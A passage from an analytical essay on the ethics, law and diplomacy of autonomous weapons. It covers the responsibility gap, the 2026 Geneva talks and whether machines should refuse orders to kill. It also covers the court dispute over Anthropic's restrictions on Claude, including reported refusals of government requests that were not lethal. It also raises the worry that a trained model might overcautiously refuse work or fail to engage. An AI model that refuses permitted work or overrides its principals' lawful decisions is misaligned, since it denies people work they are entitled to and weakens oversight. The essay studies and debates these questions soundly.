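Sparrow supports the first premise by saying that the least we owe our enemies is that somebody takes responsibility for killing them. Critics mostly attack the third premise. A man who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is to blame for the bites, even though he did not choose which child it would attack. A commander who activates a weapon knowing that it may kill prisoners seems to be to blame for their deaths in the same way.

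Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible when an ordinary weapon goes astray, because they knowingly took the risk. He thinks holding them responsible becomes less fair as the machine's choices depend less on its orders and more on its own reasons. A weapon that matches radar signals against a list does not act on reasons of its own, so the person who activates it remains responsible. So his argument applies most clearly to machines far more independent than the ones armies had in 2007.

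Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the first premise. A bridge built to a proper standard may still collapse and kill people without anyone being to blame. They think states could similarly limit how often a weapon may make mistakes, and blame only those who build or use weapons that exceed the limit. But people who cross a bridge also benefit from it, whereas the four men in the Surrender case would bear the risk of the weapon's mistakes for the benefit of the army attacking them, which would probably also have set the limit.

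Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Arkin's program, which makes users type their names, uses a similar idea. This ensures that investigators have someone to punish, but punishing a volunteer for an act he could neither foresee nor prevent comes close to scapegoating.

The law also creates part of the gap. Prosecutors struggle to convict a commander who neither intended a war crime nor knew that the weapon would commit one, but legislators could make it a crime to activate a weapon recklessly. That would cover many of the cases that worry Sparrow, but not those in which the commander took every reasonable precaution. Campaigners do not think legal rules alone are enough. In a March 2026 statement to diplomats in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants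 a treaty, argued that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over the weapon.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an argument that would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. They imagine a racist who has always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country inhabited mainly by that group invades his own, he happily joins the army. He follows all the rules of war and kills only lawful targets. Most people still find something seriously wrong with what he does.

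The argument runs as follows:

1. The racist soldier's killings are morally defective, although a good soldier would have killed the same people.
2. The defect must lie in his reasons, since nothing else is different.
3. A machine cannot kill for the right reasons either, because it cannot act for moral reasons at all.
4. Therefore its killings are morally defective in at least one respect, however well it chooses its targets.

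The conclusion is modest, because an act can be defective in one respect and still be the best option. If an autonomous weapon would kill far fewer civilians than human soldiers would, that benefit might outweigh the defect.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a reason to doubt the second premise. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he argues that a person's reasons usually affect what we should think of him, not whether his act is permissible. If the racist soldier is about to shoot an invader who is firing on a village, we would not tell him to lower his rifle until he had a better motive. His hatred shows that he is a bad man, but the shot may still be permissible.

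Even if the racist's reasons make his killings worse, having bad reasons is different from having none. He treats his victims with contempt, whereas a machine has no attitude towards them. The example therefore does not establish that the absence of good reasons is a defect in itself, which Purves and his co-authors need for their argument.

Another objection is that the relevant reasons belong to the commander, who may activate the weapon for an excellent reason, such as stopping an invasion. Defenders of the argument can answer that this is his reason for sending the weapon, not for killing the particular man it selects. But an artillery officer's only reason for killing a particular man in a trench is that the man is one of the enemy soldiers there. If that reason is good enough for artillery, defenders have to explain why it isn't good enough for the autonomous weapon.

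### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to pause the development of autonomous weapons. He argued that a human being should deliberate before taking a life and should bear the burden of that decision. Because a machine can only process data, a person it selects and kills dies as an object, even if he was a lawful target, and has nobody to ask for mercy.

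Asaro had made a more legal version of the argument in 2012. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, and he argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether there is sufficient reason for it. An automatic process cannot do this. Similarly, a computer that convicted defendants without a judge would deny them a fair trial even if every verdict were correct.

The obvious reply is that other ways of killing respect dignity no better. A man under artillery or missile fire cannot plead for mercy, and a frightened conscript who fires at a shape in the smoke hardly considers the value of the life he is ending. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has similarly argued that it makes little difference to victims whether the weapon that kills them has a crew. Amanda Sharkey, although she opposes autonomous weapons, concluded in 2019 that they offend against dignity in several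 ways but are not unique in this, and that opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

Defenders can answer that someone deliberated before launching the missile, and that the conscript was at least able to hesitate. George Orwell described having a clear shot at an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". The law would have permitted the shot, and a weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have fired.

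But soldiers do not often show this kind of mercy, and it must be weighed against the lives a more accurate machine might save. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, accepting the dignity argument would mean letting some civilians die so that a human could decide whether to kill the soldiers.

Asaro's version also fits policing better than war. Police must have a reason for shooting the particular person in front of them, so somebody has to consider that person. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemies because of their status, without considering them individually. If a killing is arbitrary whenever nobody has considered the individual, then the artillery officer kills arbitrarily too. In the Camp case, the argument seems to count as much against traditional warfare as against robots.

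### Whether the arguments also apply to remote control

The dignity argument appears in two rows of the table because deliberation and the chance to ask for mercy lead to different results.

| Argument | A human steers and fires | A human approves a target the machine proposes | A human activates the weapon against a class of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Does not apply, because the operator chose the target | Applies if the human had no real chance to check | Applies if the machine's choices are unpredictable |
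| Right reasons | Does not apply, if the operator has good reasons | Applies if the human approves without considering the reasons | Applies |
| Dignity as deliberation | Does not apply | Depends on how much time and information the human has | Applies |
| Dignity as a chance to ask for mercy | Applies unless the victim can communicate with the operator | Applies more strongly, because the human may see only a summary | Applies |

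The only objection to remote-controlled killing as such is that the target should have a chance to ask for mercy, and it also applies to bombers and artillery. A drone pilot may watch someone for hours before firing and so know more about him than a gunner could. In Dallas, police negotiated with Micah Johnson for two hours before they killed him with a robot, so the objection is weak in his case. Anyone who thinks killing him was wrong needs a different argument, such as that the police could have kept him contained.

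### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States does not require a human to choose each target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other media that it was "not a major policy change" and that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon system.

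Neither version defines "appropriate levels", as the Arms Control Association pointed out after the 2023 revision. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. It also said that human judgment requires involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. On this reading, the commander who activates a weapon against enemy soldiers in the valley has exercised judgment over every death that follows.

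The directive's main safeguard is that senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The 2023 version exempts some supervised systems, such as those that defend bases and ships from sudden attack, but only if their targets are objects. The directive doesn't forbid weapons that select people as targets, but they need senior approval. Once such a weapon is approved, a US commander could activate it against the thirty sleeping men.

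The directive does not cover mines, although a mine is about as far from a human decision as a weapon can be. It also does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, which is a significant gap if software proposes the targets and a separate, ordinary weapon attacks them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software, from the sensors to the choice of target, as a weapon system.

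CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. Congress may define the standard itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would require systems to allow human supervision, let operators intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help close the responsibility gap, because investigators could find out what the commander's weapon had detected before it fired.

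American allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the US phrase with the British defence ministry's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each phrase largely lets the state using the weapon decide what is appropriate.

### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. It has not published the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed and described it in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require the armed forces to adopt "completely autonomous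 systems".

When the human's role changes from initiating attacks to monitoring them, doing nothing has a different result. If an operator has to approve each attack and is distracted, confused or slow, the weapon does not fire. If the AI starts the attack and the operator can only stop it, the same lapse lets the attack go ahead. In the Surrender case, the four men would live under the first arrangement unless somebody decided to kill them. Under the second, a machine that misread their surrender would kill them unless somebody noticed the mistake and stopped the attack in time.

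The doctrine also warns that reliance on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It makes commanders formally responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. But Sparrow asks whether it would be fair to blame a commander for a choice he had no real opportunity to review.

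The department, which had fallen out with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons, told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It said its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The statement does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because it describes present practice while the chapter describes the future, but it gives no assurance that the practice will continue. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, a naval gun that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles, unless the department does not count the gun's software as AI.

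Some targeting experts hope that more AI will reduce mistakes. Software could, for example, compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything unusual for a human to examine. None of the arguments for tying a human decision closely to the death count against this use, because the software can only delay or prevent an attack.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems for all the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The policy on human judgment will therefore apply to more weapons.

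### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group worked on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding.

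The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dates the adoption to 4 September because he "stopped the clock" that evening so the session could officially finish on time. The report is not binding. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

In den Bosch summarised the elements a week later, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon and a statement that the law of armed conflict applies to such weapons. They also call for human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how humans should exercise both. Others cover reducing risks throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability.

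The description of an autonomous weapon took years to negotiate because it determines what any rules will cover. Sari (2026), a legal working paper on how weapons select targets, compares definitions that refer to weapons which "select and engage" targets with the chair's formula, "identify, select, and engage". Adding "identify" could narrow the definition. If a weapon must perform all three tasks to count as autonomous, a state could argue that the rules don't cover its weapon because a human identified the target. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates also debated the ICRC's suggested wording for these functions in September 2025.

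### What negotiators removed

The text lost several provisions as it was revised, including one that would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This limit appeared in drafts up to December 2025 but was gone by July 2026. The ICRC wanted it restored, and gave the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but it may have returned to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank hardly ever changes to civilian use, so an order to attack tanks goes out of date much more slowly.

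For the draft of 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

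More cuts followed before the group adopted the text. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It covers only the law of armed conflict, not international law in general. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions.

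Dropping the predictability requirement matters most for the responsibility gap, which is widest when a commander cannot foresee what a weapon will do. The July draft had required weapons to identify, select and engage targets in adequately predictable and reliable ways. The final elements keep a weaker requirement. According to in den Bosch, the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

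States also disagree about what they accepted. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct human control at every stage. It added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand. On that interpretation, the text permits the commander's order in the valley, provided the attack complies with existing law.

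### The main positions

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed ban uses the words "presence, proximity or contact", which the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines also uses to define them. Under the ban, an army could not activate an autonomous weapon to find and kill the soldiers in the Camp case. The ICRC also fears that police would eventually use such weapons. It thinks their use probably could not meet the standard for policing, which allows force only as a last resort.

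Support for negotiations grew during 2026. Before the September session, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. After the session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties, which is a majority of the convention's members. Austria's delegate said another round of discussion would solve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate. He acknowledged that the adopted text was well below his country's expectations, but considered it a solid basis.

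The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States also sought more flexibility in the September text on how humans exercise judgment. In March, bdnews24 (2026) reported that both governments argue existing law is sufficient.

Russia explained its reasons after the report was finished. Its delegate said that he saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce humanitarian harm. He called human control important for compliance with the law, but said each state should choose how to exercise it. A state could accept that principle and still decide that activating a weapon is enough control. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who decides what counts as control.

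### The mandate of November 2026

The parties took up the report at a five-day review conference in Geneva. Early on 21 November 2026, they agreed to give an expert group two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons the law of armed conflict can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

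The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, as saying that a binding treaty is "still open; it's not closed". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and noted that 163 states had voted to call for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's First Committee the month before. Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down".

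Because the convention works by consensus, the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did in 1997 after the convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States and Russia have not.

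## Whether a machine should be able to refuse a lawful order to kill

The Geneva talks are about how much a human must decide before a weapon fires. Suppose the human has decided and given the machine the order. If the machine cannot refuse, it will obey unlawful orders as well as lawful ones, and the four men in the Surrender case will die. If it can refuse, its commander no longer fully controls it, and it may hold fire when other people's lives depend on the shot.

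Armies already face this dilemma, because soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, yet few people think this makes an army ungovernable. A machine-gunner who refuses to shoot prisoners takes no authority from the commander, who never had the authority to order it. A machine that refused only unlawful orders would be just as compatible with human command. But no real machine will be that accurate, so one that can refuse unlawful orders will also refuse some lawful ones by mistake.

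### Refusing, objecting and acting alone

To refuse unlawful orders, a machine must recognise the facts and apply the law, but it does not have to judge whether the law is right. Arkin's ethical governor can refuse such orders, although two officers together can overrule it.

A machine could also refuse lawful orders on ethical grounds. In the Camp case, it might decline because it never kills anyone, or because it judges this particular war to be unjust. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a similar distinction for humans, a rule that exempted people from military service if they objected to all wars but not if they objected only to a particular one. A robot with an absolute ban on killing resembles someone who objects to all wars. Its commander knows in advance that it won't fight and can have it carry the wounded instead. The commander of a robot that judged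 each war for itself might learn its decision only when the attack was due to begin.

Acting without orders goes further than refusing them. A robot that shot the gunman after the officer had told it to wait would have taken over the decision to kill. Asimov's First Law combines all these powers, because it overrides orders and also requires robots to rescue people. An engineer can separate them by building a machine that may refuse to fire but may never fire on its own initiative.

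### A power only to hold fire

A machine that can refuse an order to kill but cannot kill without one seems safer because it cannot start a killing that no human wanted. If it refuses by mistake, its commander can often use another weapon or send a person, but nobody can undo a mistaken killing.

In the Hostage case there is no other weapon and no time. Four hostages are in danger, and based on the earlier estimates, a mistaken refusal would lose 3.2 − 0.37, or about 2.8, innocent lives, not counting the gunman's death.

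Whether the power to refuse saves lives overall depends on how often robots obey unlawful orders and how often they refuse lawful ones. Suppose a force gives its robots 1,000 orders to kill, and 10 of them are unlawful. The robots refuse 90% of the unlawful orders and, by mistake, 2% of the lawful ones. If each unlawful order would have killed four prisoners, the refusals save 9 × 4 = 36 people. But the robots also refuse about 20 lawful orders, and if each of those resembles the Hostage case, about 56 innocent people die. For the power to refuse to save lives overall, the rate of mistaken refusals would have to fall below about 1.3%. If an equally good human marksman could step in half the time, about 28 people would die instead of 56, and the power to refuse would save lives overall even at 2%.

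These figures are invented, and most lawful orders in war are not rescues. When a robot wrongly refuses to attack a sleeping camp, thirty enemy soldiers live, and the resulting harm is whatever they do later. The case for letting machines refuse is therefore stronger where delay does little harm, and weaker where the machine is the only thing protecting someone. A naval gun that doesn't fire at an incoming missile may leave everyone aboard its own ship to die. Opponents can also exploit a machine that refuses predictably. A gunman who knows that the robot won't shoot anyone with raised hands could raise his own between shots.

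One compromise is for the machine to decline the shot, explain why, and pass control to a human, without obstructing anyone who then fires or switches it off. In the Hostage case, the officer could take the controls and shoot the gunman himself, if the handover was finished before the gunman acted. In the Surrender case, the same handover would let the commander shoot the prisoners. But he would have to commit the crime himself, with a record of the warning he had ignored, and some commanders would stop at that point.

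### Five conditions for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, described software that lets a robot turn down an order and give its reason. They proposed that a robot should accept a command only if it meets five conditions:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do what the speaker wants.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now.
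4. Social role: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. Permissibility: doing it violates no norm.

Robots had mostly needed only excuses based on ignorance or inability. For the last two conditions, Briggs and Scheutz wrote a rule in logic:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts what the speaker wants as a goal if it is obliged to do it and does not have permission not to. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do most things, but only an administrator can give it certain goals. A police force could restrict killing in the same way, so that only a senior officer could order it.

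In one example, a robot may decline orders under a single principle, which allows any agent to decline an action that might harm any agent, including itself. A person tells a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to walk forward while it is standing at the edge of a surface. Its sonar detects no support ahead, so it declines. The person repeats the order, and the robot answers that walking forward is unsafe. When the person promises to catch it, it walks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, this reverses the priority of Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot puts its own safety ahead of obedience.

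The table applies the conditions to the three cases, first with that safety principle and then with the relevant law in its place.

| Condition | Hostage case | Camp case | Surrender case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and capacity | Met if the robot can hit one man in a room full of hostages | Met | Met |
| Priority and timing | Met only if it can fire before the gunman does | Met | Met |
| Social role | Met, because the officer has the legal power to order the shot | Met | Met, because the man giving the order is its commander |
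| Permissibility under the safety principle | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Permissibility under the law | Met | Met | Not met |

Under the safety principle, the robot would refuse every order to kill. Replacing that principle with the law gives the result most armies would want, but the formula must then change too. The law usually allows an officer who may shoot to hold fire instead. If a programmer entered that as a permission not to shoot, the robot would refuse every lawful order to kill, because the formula lets any permission to decline override an order. An order is supposed to turn an optional act into a required one. The second part of the rule should therefore require only that the law permit φ, which gives obl(α, φ) ∧ per(α, φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

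A harder problem is that the robot gave up its objection because a human promised to catch it, and it could not check that promise. In the Surrender case, the commander could tell the robot that the four men have grenades under their coats. He might be lying, but he might also be right, since some soldiers do fake surrender. If the robot always believes him, a dishonest superior can overcome its refusal by lying, but if it never does, it may ignore something that he knows and it doesn't. A designer could require stronger evidence when a false statement would lead to a death, but would then have to decide how strong.

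Briggs and Scheutz described their demonstrations as proofs of concept that still needed systematic testing. Briggs, Williams and colleagues later argued in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that it is critical for robots to be able to reject commands that violate norms and could harm people. Asked about illegal military orders in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs said much of the interest in the subject began with Arkin's work.

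### AI that obeys the law before its owner

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed a general version of the power to refuse unlawful orders in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They discuss AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should design these agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law, unlike what they call an "AI henchman", which would break the law for that person.

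The argument for law-following machines is strongest for governments. A ruler who wants to commit a crime on a large scale has always needed many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or talk. That check disappears if obedient machines do the work instead, but law-following machines would restore part of it.

The proposal would also change existing law, which imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe and his co-authors want legislators to impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. A robot could then itself violate the law against killing prisoners, and nobody would first have to attribute the killing to a human who used the robot.

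The proposal implies that a machine would obey a lawful order to kill. Designing weapons is not the article's purpose, but a law-following drone would shoot the gunman and attack the camp if those acts were lawful, and it would spare the four prisoners. It would refuse to shoot even the gunman in San Francisco, because the city has banned police from killing with robots. The proposal therefore gives up the rule against harming humans and relies on the law to determine which humans a machine may kill.

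That works well where the law is clear, but less well where lawyers disagree, as they do on whether soldiers must capture an enemy they could safely take prisoner. It also matters whose interpretation the machine follows. In 2010, lawyers in the US Justice Department concluded that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda figure in Yemen, and a drone strike killed him the next year. Critics thought the killing was unlawful. A machine that deferred to the government's lawyers would have fired, so it would have been no better a check on the government than those lawyers were. If the machine had instead reached its own conclusion, it would have been deciding a question that American courts never settled.

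### How people judge a cancelled strike

People will judge machines for obeying or refusing orders to kill. Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz, who co-wrote the five conditions, studied these judgements in *AI in the Sky* (2019). In three surveys, participants read about a strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. Superiors had approved the strike. Cancelling it would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. Some participants read about a human drone pilot, others about an autonomous drone or an AI agent. They said what the pilot or machine should do, and how much blame it deserved for what it did.

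About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI agent, but only 51% were comfortable making them about the autonomous drone. Those who were comfortable held humans and machines to the same standard, and more than 80% of them said the strike should go ahead.

But participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while the decision made less difference to how much they blamed the machines. Malle and his co-authors think people see a pilot more readily than a machine as part of a chain of command, which gives the pilot a justification for launching but not for cancelling. If that is right, a superior's order protects a human from blame in a way that it does not protect a machine.

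A much larger follow-up, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, reported thirteen studies with 7,670 participants, based on versions of the trolley problem. People again applied broadly the same norms to humans and robots. But they blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing rather than sacrificing one person to save several, which looks like the opposite of the earlier finding.

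The follow-up was not a direct replication, because nobody in a trolley problem has received an order or an approval. That may explain the difference, since a pilot who cancels an approved strike departs from his superiors' decision, whereas people sympathise with a bystander who can't bring himself to make a terrible choice. These studies can't settle whether a machine should refuse, because people may blame the wrong party. They do suggest that if a police robot held fire in the Hostage case and the hostages died, the public would not readily forgive the robot or the police force that bought it.

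### "All lawful uses"

The dispute over refusal reached the American courts in 2026, in a case about Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude Gov for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms, and in July 2025 gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

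That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two prohibitions. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company's view that today's models are not "reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Anthropic let the military use Claude in weapons development, as RedState notes, so it was not defending a rule that machines must never help to kill.

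The disagreement was about substance, because US law does not forbid autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 allows them with senior approval, so "all lawful uses" could have covered a weapon that selects the thirty men in the camp as its targets.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

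On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense).

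### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute before her, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not do this. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Any new version must replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before use.

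By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and based its case on its distrust of Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before declaring it a danger. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael was still negotiating and told Amodei that they were "very close". Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

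The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other statute, section 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

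Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include training a model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the trainer's motive. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Henderson replied that Congress had in mind threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as writing that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

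| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, because Anthropic got no hearing beforehand | Yes, because it got prompt notice and a chance to object |
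| Result | Section 3252 designation unlawful | Section 4713 designation stands |

Both rulings could remain in force because the statutes differ, although the courts disagreed about the government's reasons. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider boycott is unlawful.

### Did the company refuse, or the model?

A refusal by the model could prevent a killing that a contract limit would not. Suppose the commander in the Camp case put Claude Gov in charge of an autonomous drone. That would break the usage policy, but according to Lin, Anthropic could enforce the policy only through the contract, not by technical means. The company would probably not know about the breach. If it found out, it could end the contract or sue, but the thirty men would already be dead. If training had made the model decline to select human targets, the drone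 would hold fire regardless of the contract.

The D.C. Circuit was worried about Claude's refusals. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the record, Claude turned down some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material on violence. None of these was an order to kill. Lin attributed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

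Katsas connected the two kinds of limit, writing that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". His prediction was about future models and Lin's finding was about the policy as it stood, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But they differ over how well testing would reveal a trained refusal before anyone relied on the model. Tests can catch a consistent refusal, but they may miss one that appears only in the kinds of rare circumstances that combat often produces.

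The demand for "all lawful uses" did not fully address the Pentagon's fear either. The phrase sets out what a customer may do with a model but does not guarantee how the model will behave. A supplier could agree to it and still deliver a model that refuses to process descriptions of violence because its training made it overcautious. The Pentagon would need a separate promise about the model's behaviour, and tests to confirm it.

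The majority's reading could also affect law-following AI. If restricting a product's function counts as manipulation whatever the supplier's reason, then training a model to refuse unlawful orders seems to count too. The government would still have to show that such a refusal endangered national security, which would be awkward to argue in public. But it could say that the model might mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, which is close to the argument it has just won.

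### The strongest arguments on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that suppliers' restrictions undermine both authority and reliability. Commanders answer to elected leaders, and sometimes to courts, for the results of an operation, and a software company does not. A restriction may also apply in circumstances the company did not foresee, such as an attack that leaves no time for a human to approve each shot. If every supplier added its own rules, commanders could not know what their forces would do.

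The best example for this argument is Michael's claim that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. In the Hostage case, the officer would have to phone a company while the gunman raised his rifle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the call concerned an exception that the company was offering. Still, a fixed prohibition would interfere less with command than an exception that depended on a phone call, because the military could plan around the prohibition.

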